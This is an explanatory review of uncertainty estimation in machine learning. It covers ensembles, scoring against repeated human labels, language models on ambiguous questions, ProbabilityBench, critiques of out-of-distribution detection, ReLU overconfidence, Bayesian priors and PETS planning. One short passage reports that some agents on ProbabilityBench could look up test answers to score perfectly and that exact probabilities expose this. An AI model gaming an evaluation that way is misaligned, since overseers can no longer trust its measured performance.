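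*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) extends the finding to larger image models and offers an explanation. Suppose we group many networks into several ensembles and treat each ensemble's average prediction as a single member. If single networks have a prediction variance of 0.04, averages of ten have a variance of 0.004 and averages of a hundred have 0.0004, so the disagreement nearly vanishes without any new data. A very large network may work like an average of many smaller ones inside it, which would make a few large networks agree for the same reason. The paper proposes splitting a large network back into smaller ones to recover the disagreement, and calls this a first step.

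If the explanation is right, the shrinking estimate accurately measures only how much a network depends on its random seed, which does decrease as the network averages more. The amount the network would change with a new dataset need not shrink, and neither need the errors that all such networks share. The collapse would then be an extreme form of what Jiménez and colleagues found in ensembles of small networks.

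### Many human labels for one image

If fifty people label the same photograph, and forty say "cat" and ten say "dog", the distribution of their answers can be treated as the true one. Under log loss, a classifier that gives each label a probability of one half then has an expected loss of 1 bit. The best possible prediction has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, so the classifier's excess error is 0.28 bits. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use this excess error to score fourteen methods directly. They sort the test images by a method's epistemic estimate, discard the most uncertain ones step by step, and track the average excess error of the rest, which falls quickly if the estimate is good.

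The data are CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs; DCIC, a set of eight specialist image collections with subjects such as plankton and tree species; and APPA-REAL, which has several guesses at the age of each face. For all of these, Paplhám and colleagues also ranked the methods by their success at the usual tasks: detecting out-of-distribution inputs, choosing data to label (active learning), and withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong (selective prediction). The table shows how well each ranking agrees with the ranking by excess error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

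| Compared with the ranking by excess error | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of inputs close to the training data | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Detection of inputs far from the training data | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Excess error again, with another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

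(For DCIC the paper gives one figure for both kinds of detection.) The last row shows that random variation between runs can't explain the disagreement between tasks, although three of the eight DCIC collections had rankings too unstable to use. Paplhám and colleagues also report cases where a method ranks at the top on one task and at the bottom on another.

Paplhám and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tasks, each of which has a different ideal score. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the best possible score is an input's density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density in the training distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels, so an unfamiliar image should be flagged even if the model classifies it perfectly. In active learning, the best example to label is the one that most improves the retrained model across all inputs, so a very rare kind of image is hardly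 worth labeling even if the model's error on it is large.

They tested that last point by choosing images to label according to the *true* excess error, computed from the annotators' answers. On DCIC this worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. On APPA-REAL it beat random choice by 3% to 8%. Ordinary scores, such as predictive entropy, generally did better on both. A method can therefore help choose which data to collect even if it estimates a model's errors poorly, as Bickford Smith and colleagues had found for mutual information.

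Excess error's large share of the expected loss explains the close agreement with selective prediction. On CIFAR-10H, excess error made up 69% of the typical classifier's expected loss, and the images with the most expected loss were nearly always those with the most excess error. A method that estimates only total uncertainty will do well on such data, so good results there don't establish that a method has separated the two kinds. The rankings by expected loss and excess error differed on one tree collection, Treeversity#6, where their correlation was only 0.25 for networks trained on the annotators' full distributions. These networks had learned much of the human disagreement, so less of their remaining loss was excess.

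Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a user limits both expected loss and excess error, the best rule for declining predictions uses a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. Separate estimates of the two are therefore more useful in principle than a single estimate. Current methods gained little from the separation, even on the two collections where an advantage could have shown. The best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal on those collections than its best single estimate.

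The annotators' answers only approximate the true label probabilities. With fifty labels and two plausible classes, even a perfect forecaster would appear to have an excess error of about 0.014 bits, because the observed fractions differ slightly from the true ones. With five labels the figure is roughly ten times as large, and some of the collections have only a few labels per image. Human disagreement also measures how people label a small, blurred photograph, even though the animal in it was either a cat or a dog. Finally, the excess error combines the effects of too little data, poor optimisation and the wrong class of models. Jiménez and colleagues can separate some of these causes by retraining, which isn't possible with repeated labels alone. With repeated labels, however, shared bias is counted as the model's error and not as noise.

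### Language models and ambiguous questions

Most tests of uncertainty in language models use questions with one right answer. The true distribution puts all its probability on that answer, so any spread in the model's answers is a sign of error. If the model splits its probability equally between the right answer and a wrong one, the entropy of its answers and its excess error are both 1 bit. If a question instead has two equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of one half, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the excess error is zero. A score computed from the model's answer probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases.

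Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built two sets of questions with known answer distributions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They found that current uncertainty estimators work well on unambiguous questions but perform nearly randomly on ambiguous ones. MAQA\* draws on *MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several correct answers. In that earlier work, scores also got worse on questions with several answers, and by more than on the original AmbigQA questions, most of which call for one answer.

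*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains that the distributions in MAQA\* come from counting how often, in three large collections of text, each valid answer occurs together with keywords from the question. If one of two valid answers occurs 600 times and the other 200 times, their "true" probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The method doesn't rely on any model's predictions, but it measures how often people write about an answer. A river that features in many novels isn't a more correct answer to "Name a river in France" than an obscure one, but a model that gave every valid answer equal weight would be penalised.

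Ambiguity can also push uncertainty scores in opposite directions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several correct answers raised the scores of correct responses, so they overlapped more with the scores of wrong ones. Underspecified questions had the reverse effect. A model asked "When did the war end?" may settle on one war and give the same date every time. Methods that measure variation among repeated answers then find none, so the uncertainty score is lower than for questions the model gets wrong. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked better for underspecified questions, but only with some models.

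ProbabilityBench uses invented scenarios so that the true probabilities are known exactly. Dai and colleagues define a set of hidden factors, their probabilities, and a fixed rule that determines the outcome from them. A short memo states some of the factors, and summing over the possible values of the rest, weighted by their probabilities, gives the exact chance of each outcome. One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession, with strong cash flow and little access to new loans, whose chance of default is 0.123. A model that predicts 0.25 has an excess error of 0.07 bits. Scoring that prediction against a single recorded outcome would give a loss of 2 bits if the company defaulted and 0.42 bits if it did not, and the excess error can't be determined from either figure.

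Sixteen models saw 25 labelled memos before each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average excess error at predicting the outcome of peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest at predicting loan defaults and at detecting a hidden message in a file name. Dai and colleagues also gave one model, Jev, more examples, which reduced its error for peer review and defaults but hardly changed it for hidden messages. Jev would therefore need a better way of using the examples it has to improve at detecting hidden messages.

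Knowing the exact probabilities also makes it possible to detect cheating that raises ordinary test scores. Some agents could look up the test answers and reach perfect accuracy on the recorded outcomes. Those answers scored worse against the true probabilities than the best prediction from the memo alone, because the recorded outcomes depend partly on chance.

The main comparison in ProbabilityBench scores only the probabilities that the models give. It doesn't test whether a model can identify which of its probabilities are far off, which is the purpose of an epistemic estimate. The exact error is known for every memo, so the same tasks could test this, although only for invented worlds with simple rules and two possible outcomes.

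## Benchmark tests of out-of-distribution detection

An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a picture of a cactus given to a network trained on cats and dogs. Researchers often test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they distinguish such inputs, partly because the test is easy to set up and doesn't require knowing the true probability of any label. A researcher trains a classifier on one collection of images, mixes test images from that collection with images from elsewhere, and checks whether the outside images get higher uncertainty scores.

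*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, as with a blurred photograph of a cat. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to a class the model was not trained on, so every label it can give is wrong. Semantic shifts can be near (dogs, for a network trained to recognise cats) or far (aeroplanes).

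The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two unfamiliar images score 0.3 and 0.6. The 0.6 is higher than all three familiar scores and the 0.3 is higher than two of them, so the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a thousand doesn't change it.

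A second measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the FPR@95 is 60%. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 400 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 familiar ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

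There is also no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution". D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, count an input as out-of-distribution if it is unlikely or impossible under the training distribution. This definition covers all unfamiliar inputs, so a benchmark can sample only a tiny fraction of them. They suggest generating inputs that the model is certain about and checking whether these resemble the training data.

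### Why plausible models should disagree far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning point out that linking out-of-distribution detection to epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the models consistent with the data agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Some Bayesian models do behave this way. One is a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, in which the correlation between the function's values at two inputs is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs in units of a chosen length scale. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a single observation, the epistemic variance at distance $d$ from that observation is

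$$1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1}.$$

Uncertainty starts at 1 everywhere, and data reduce it only nearby. It is 0.09 at the observation, 0.67 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. It therefore behaves much like an inverted estimate of the data's density.

Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee that epistemic uncertainty is high far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model class with only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have identified the right one, no epistemic uncertainty is left, even at inputs far from the data.

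In the problem with one unknown weight, $y = wx + \varepsilon$, epistemic variance can even be higher at a training input than at an input without data. If the only observation is at $x = 10$, the posterior variance of $w$ is $1/101$ and the epistemic variance of a prediction is $x^2/101$, which is 0.99 at the training input and 0.01 at $x = 1$. A detector using this estimate would flag the training input before the unfamiliar one. The posterior is exact, and the estimate is correct given the model, because all the possible lines pass through the origin and their predictions differ little near it.

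### Rising confidence in ReLU networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such classifiers become more and more confident as inputs move far from the training data.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and in each region its class scores are linear functions of the input. An input that moves outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows steadily. If there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence at distance $t$ is $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$, which is 0.73 at 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at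 20. The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same slope in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To see whether this matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then projected these images back into the valid range. On all four datasets tested, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the projected images.

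A single network's confidence does not measure epistemic uncertainty, but the theorem also applies to each member of an ensemble. Far enough from the training data, every member is nearly certain of its prediction. The mutual information score is then high only if the members predict different classes, and the theorem does not determine whether they do.

A different architecture can prevent the rise in confidence. In radial basis function networks, units respond only to inputs near their centres. Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities these networks predict approach equality far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to an ordinary network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Both results concern distance in input space, where a photograph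 of a dog is not far from photographs of cats, so neither helps much with near shifts.

Hein and colleagues also tried changing the training. In one version, half of each training batch was noise, and the network learned to assign equal probability to every class for those images. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network on the altered images. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

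| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Altered noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, other classes) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Altered noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.035 is far worse than chance and means that the ordinary network was more confident about nearly all of the altered noise than about real photographs. Training on noise also improved the detection of house numbers, which were not in the training data, but not of CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble those in CIFAR-10.

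### The influence of the prior

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) uses exact posteriors to test whether approximation is the only obstacle to better detection. With a suitable prior, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture, so its posterior can be computed exactly.

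Henning and colleagues trained Gaussian processes on points from two clusters. With the squared exponential kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a ReLU network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. They note that, unlike the squared exponential kernel, the ReLU kernel gives a prior whose uncertainty varies across inputs, and its covariances do not seem to reflect the distance between inputs. Finite-width networks, which they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved like their infinite-width counterparts.

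D'Angelo and Henning extended the work to other architectures and priors. Networks with cosine units behaved almost like the squared exponential kernel on the clusters. When they changed only the scale of the prior on the weights, both versions fitted the data well but had very different uncertainty away from it. A researcher therefore can't tell from how well a prior predicts on familiar inputs whether it will detect unfamiliar ones.

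Their tests on images are less conclusive. They trained an exact, infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images to distinguish two digits, and found regions of low uncertainty that contained no digits. They also compared the most uncertain digit with the least uncertain picture of clothing, and the digit had a much higher uncertainty. This shows that the two groups overlap, but almost any imperfect detector would produce such a pair, and the comparison doesn't show how large the overlap is.

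One remedy is to choose a prior on the weights that makes the network's functions resemble those of a better-behaved Gaussian process. According to D'Angelo and Henning, the available methods can enforce this only on inputs that the user specifies in advance. Specifying where a model should be uncertain is similar to training it on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Good detection can also conflict with good prediction. D'Angelo and Henning compared a squared exponential kernel with a periodic one on data with a known repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared test error (0.014 versus 0.029, with wide error bars), but its uncertainty was low even far outside the range of the data, because it extends the pattern there. If the pattern does continue, this low uncertainty is justified, yet it would count as a failure on a detection benchmark.

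### Exact posteriors on shifted images

Izmailov and colleagues found that their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference was six percentage points less accurate than a deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But they also report that Bayesian neural networks did well at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A simple example shows how one cause could produce both results.

Suppose some pixels in the corner are black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to these pixels have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior, say with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them to 0 instead. If noise sets nine of these pixels to 1, the change has no effect on the ordinary network, but each network sampled from the posterior adds the sum of nine random weights to the input of a hidden unit.

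Because a ReLU unit is nonlinear, these random sums don't average out as they would in a linear model. A unit whose input should be −1 should output 0, but with the random sum added, its average output across the sampled networks is about 0.76. Later layers then receive signals unrelated to the image, which can lower accuracy. The random sums also differ between sampled networks, so the networks disagree, the epistemic score rises and the corrupted image is easier to detect.

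Photographs rarely have pixels that are always black, but the same argument applies to any combination of pixels that hardly varies in the training images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines Bayesian averaging on shifted inputs. D'Angelo and Henning cite it for priors that encode how a network should generalise to such inputs. A prior that made the sampled networks ignore the corner pixels would improve their accuracy and remove the disagreement that made the corruption detectable.

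### Comparisons of many methods

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks. Their main experiments used ImageNet, where one method was too unstable to run. They gave the other eighteen the same pretrained network, trained each for 50 passes over the data and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. For methods with a second-order distribution, they tried up to fourteen ways of reducing it to a single score and kept the best one for each task.

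In the detection task, half of the images were ordinary ImageNet test photographs and half were photographs with artificial corruptions at severity level two, which lowered accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training data, came first. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also fits a density to the features, came last with an AUROC of 0.675, so the use of feature densities is unlikely to explain the Mahalanobis method's success. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that it came first because it was the only method trained to detect corruptions of that severity. Its advantage disappeared at severity level three.

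The same method did badly at other tasks. Its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, whereas the scores of nearly all the other methods had rank correlations with that disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46. It also couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. Most other methods could, although their AUROC was within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

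Mucsányi and colleagues also split the uncertainty with the entropy formulas. For all twelve methods with a second-order distribution, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 across the ImageNet images. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and therefore harder to learn. They estimated this expected correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing annotators' disagreement with the models' own epistemic estimates. Errors in those epistemic estimates would tend to lower the correlation, so the true figure could be higher.

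In many cases, another score detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the epistemic estimate did. Among the methods with a second-order distribution, the best detector was the Shallow Ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of the network. But it did no better than a single ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues used the estimates from the entropy formulas as its detection scores.

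Uncertainty estimates can become unreliable on shifted data. Mucsányi and colleagues credit earlier benchmarks, including one by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues from 2019, with drawing attention to this problem. They found it again on CIFAR-10, where uncertainty scores became worse at identifying wrong predictions as corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, however, the scores from every method except Mahalanobis identified wrong predictions almost equally well at every level of corruption, even when accuracy fell below 25%. ImageNet's larger and more varied training set may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different architectures.

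Rankings on small datasets are a poor guide to rankings on larger ones. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was 0.5 or less. The more recent *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four from ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores beat their ordinary counterparts, but this is limited evidence that they would do so on larger datasets. Bayesian methods would be expected to have an advantage on small training sets, because many different networks fit the data and the choice between them is a large part of the uncertainty.

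### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think that better scores or larger benchmarks can't solve the problem. A classifier learns to tell its training classes apart, so its uncertainty score measures uncertainty about which of those labels is right. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

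In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector can't be trained on the unfamiliar images it will face. The classifier still made errors on difficult datasets, and they treat those errors as a floor for any method that uses the same features. Strictly, it is a floor only for linear methods, since a more flexible classifier might separate the features better. The floor falls slowly as models get larger, and it was still above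 5% for the largest model they tested, which had been pretrained on images from across the internet.

A second source of error is that useful features are mixed with irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that were best for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar images will appear.

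Scores based on the predicted probabilities instead confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but hard to label because they contain objects from several classes. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across fourteen models, the scores' average FPR@95 was above 60%.

Li and colleagues also criticise epistemic scores, which are supposed to ignore ambiguity. They argue that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as a model sees more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary network.

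The AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, which weakens this argument. In the one-weight problem with $n$ observations at $x = 1$, the epistemic variance is $x^2/(n+1)$. It goes to 0 everywhere as $n$ grows, but it is always a hundred times larger at $x = 10$ than at $x = 1$, so it separates the two equally well for any $n$. Li and colleagues' experiment used the highest class probability as its score, which combines both kinds of uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, ambiguity comes to dominate this score. The experiment is good evidence against using averaged predictions for detection when data are plentiful, but it doesn't show whether the epistemic part alone would fail.

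A detector that flags inputs with low estimated density can work better when the estimate is wrong. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that knows the first distribution exactly and flags unlikely inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0. Li and colleagues point out that a model that wrongly places the familiar mean very far below 0 does better, with an AUROC of 0.92, because it flags only the largest inputs. The ideal score is the ratio of the two densities, which can't be computed without knowing something about the unfamiliar distribution.

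### Detectors built for known shifts

A practical reply is that a detector only has to work on the shifts that actually occur, and several of the results above support this. The Mahalanobis method did best on the corruptions it was trained for, and Hein and colleagues' networks recognised noise almost perfectly after training on noise. If a factory's operators know that the camera lens will get dirty, they can photograph products through a dirty lens and train a detector on those images.

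The reply is less convincing when nobody can list the shifts. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on three classes: keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They mention autonomous driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs are certain to appear and differ every time.

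Training for detection can also make a model worse at its main task. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images from the original classes whose appearance had changed. For a hospital that buys a new scanner, a model that still reads the scans correctly is more useful than one that flags them all. Users therefore have to decide which changes the model should tolerate before they can judge a detector.

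### What a high score establishes

A high AUROC means that a score is usually higher on a particular set of unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. That can be enough for some purposes, such as sending unusual scans to a doctor, but it doesn't show that the score measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. If every training photograph has a date stamp in the corner and none of the unfamiliar photographs do, a program that scores photographs only by whether the stamp is missing has an AUROC of 1 without using the classifier.

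A low AUROC also doesn't prove that an epistemic estimate is bad. The periodic kernel was confident outside its data for a good reason, and a classifier that has truly learned to recognise cats should be confident about a cat in an unfamiliar setting. This is one reason for the ranking reversals that Paplhám and colleagues found.

Out-of-distribution detection also covers only part of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues count a shift between training and use as one of its five sources. The other four, which include bias and the choice of training set, can make a model badly wrong about a familiar input, and no detector of unfamiliar inputs is designed to detect these errors. Such errors can mislead an agent that plans with a learned dynamics model, even in states it has visited many times. The most important test for such an agent is therefore whether the uncertainty estimate is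 high where the model's predictions are wrong.

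## Planning with a learned model: ablations and a robot trial

A neural network tends to overfit when it has little data, which is a problem for an agent that uses one as its dynamics model from the first trial. Gaussian processes learn faster from little data but model abrupt changes poorly, such as a foot hitting the ground. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) kept the neural networks and tried to account for the networks' uncertainty with an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) notes that most recent model-based methods still simulate rollouts in the same way.

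### How PETS chooses an action

1. The agent acts at random for one trial and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains five networks. Each has its own bootstrapped dataset and predicts a mean and a variance for the change in state.
3. To choose an action, the agent draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random.
4. It simulates each candidate with 20 *particles*, which are copies of the current state that each follow their own random rollout. The candidate's score is its total reward, averaged over the particles.
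5. The *cross-entropy method* improves the candidates. It shifts the sampling distribution towards the sequences that scored best and draws a new batch, several times over.
6. The agent performs only the first action of the resulting sequence, observes the real next state and plans again from there. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.
7. After the trial, the agent adds the new data to the old and retrains the networks.

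Chua and colleagues tested step 5 separately on a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, using the simulator itself as a perfect model. Planning with five rounds of 500 candidates produced significantly more reward than planning with a single batch of 2,500 random ones.

Chua and colleagues also kept each predicted variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. Training controls the variances only near that data, and without these limits they occasionally fell to zero or became extremely large at unfamiliar states.

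Averaging over networks partly protects against model exploitation. In the earlier example of 100 worthless actions, estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1 made the best-looking action seem worth 2.5. If five networks made independent errors of that size, averaging their estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45 and the apparent worth to about 1.1. The networks in PETS learn from overlapping data, so their errors are not independent and averaging helps less than in this example.

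### Two ways of moving the particles

PETS has two variants. TS1 assigns each particle one of the five networks at random at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole rollout. TS∞ is closer to the agent's situation, since the true dynamics are unknown but do not change from step to step.

Keeping the network fixed also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Particles that share a network differ only because of the noise it predicts, which is aleatoric, while differences between the networks' average outcomes come from disagreement between the networks, which is epistemic. Suppose two particles end at positions 1 and 3 under one network, and two others end at 5 and 7 under another. Each pair has a variance of 1, so the aleatoric variance is 1. The averages, 2 and 6, are each two units from their mean of 4, so the epistemic variance is 4. The total is 5, which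 is also the variance of all four positions. In TS1, each particle would have used a mixture of networks along the way, so the particles could not be grouped by network.

With 20 particles and five networks, only four particles share each network, so the average position for each network is noisy. If the five networks were identical and the noise had a variance of 1, the split would give an aleatoric variance of 0.75 and an epistemic variance of 0.20 on average, when the correct values are 1 and 0. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) avoids a more severe version of this problem, which arises with one sample per network, by comparing the predicted distributions directly. The method does this only while the robot is collecting data. When the robot is performing a task, the method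 penalises the variance of the samples instead, because the robot should then avoid unpredictable outcomes whatever their cause.

Over a long rollout, TS1 and TS∞ can give very different results. Suppose one network predicts that a robot drifts one unit to the right at every step, the other predicts one unit to the left, and neither predicts any noise. After 100 steps, the TS∞ particles are at 100 and −100, so their standard deviation is 100. TS1 treats the disagreement between the networks as independent noise at each step, so its particles' moves mostly cancel out and their standard deviation is only 10.

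PETS doesn't use the separation. The score in step 4 is a plain average over all the particles, and Chua and colleagues leave the use of epistemic uncertainty for exploration to future work.

### What the ablation supports

Chua and colleagues compared four types of model on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. They ranked the models by final performance:

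| Rank | Model | Predicts a variance | Several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic ensemble | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Single probabilistic network | Yes | No |
| 3 | Deterministic ensemble | No | Yes |
| 4 | Single deterministic network | No | No |

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart and pole, and Chua and colleagues describe the second- and third-ranked models as close to each other. The propagation method mattered much less. They found minor differences between trajectory sampling and several simpler methods, including one that follows only the average prediction. But one method, which replaces the particles with a single normal distribution at each step, worked on simple tasks and was unreliable on the half-cheetah.

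A model of noise alone came second, which is odd because these simulations had almost no noise. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that most such experiments use deterministic environments, where the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. They suggest that the predicted variance helps because it lets a network of limited size be less precise in states it can't fit well, and because the added randomness makes the model harder to exploit. This agrees with the earlier finding that a network's noise estimate includes the network's own errors. The "aleatoric" output in PETS probably measured model error much of the time.

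The ablation is therefore good evidence that a planner benefits from accounting for its model's errors in some way, but it isn't evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps, since none of the four variants acted on the separation. Chua and colleagues did test with real noise, disturbing the agent's chosen actions by up to 20% of their range. Probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic ones.

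The ranking also depends on how the networks are trained. Lutter and colleagues made a similar comparison on five other simulated tasks, also planning with the cross-entropy method. Probabilistic ensembles again beat deterministic ones when both were trained to predict a single step, but deterministic ensembles trained on their errors over several steps matched or beat the probabilistic ones. Using several networks instead of one doubled a deterministic model's reward on one task, catching a ball in a cup, but added at most 20% on the others. Probabilistic models benefited more from the extra networks. The models were trained on a fixed set of 500 episodes that included good performances, so we can learn less from the comparison about the first few trials, when an ensemble should help most.

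More accurate predictions did not always lead to better plans. As Lutter and colleagues trained the networks on longer sequences, prediction error kept falling, but on some tasks the reward rose and then fell, and sequences of three to five steps worked best. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, every model failed, and the planner found action sequences that made the humanoid float in mid-air. Using an ensemble did not stop the planner from exploiting the model's errors in this way.

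*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) suggests that ensembles may help because their varied samples smooth the agent's value function, so that a small error in a predicted state changes that state's estimated value only slightly. Agents with a single model and explicit smoothing outperformed agents with an ensemble. Smoothing can't explain the results of PETS, which has no value function, but the finding is a reason not to infer good uncertainty estimates from good performance.

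PETS is best known for how little data it needed. On the half-cheetah, Chua and colleagues reported that it used 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two algorithms that learn without a dynamics model. These figures date from 2018 and apply to the algorithms of that time. The learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so they can't show an agent getting worse.

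### Rollouts that look too random

PETS plans with its model before every action. Many later agents instead use the model to simulate rollouts as training data for a policy, an approach called *Dyna-style* learning. It therefore matters whether the rollouts resemble what would really happen.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) argues that TS1 rollouts are too random, because picking a new network at every step adds the disagreement between networks to the noise each network predicts. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the disagreement a variance of 4, each simulated step has a variance of 5. Over ten steps of a random walk, the variance reaches 50 instead of the real system's 10, so the agent learns to cope with a system much more erratic than the real one.

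Their demonstration is a one-dimensional random walk with very little noise. They trained five tiny networks on it and simulated 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps. The TS1 rollouts spread out far more than the real ones. Rollouts from their proposed replacement, *Infoprop*, followed the real distribution closely.

### How Infoprop works

Infoprop limits where the agent uses the model, changes how it predicts the next state, and stops rollouts that have lost too much information.

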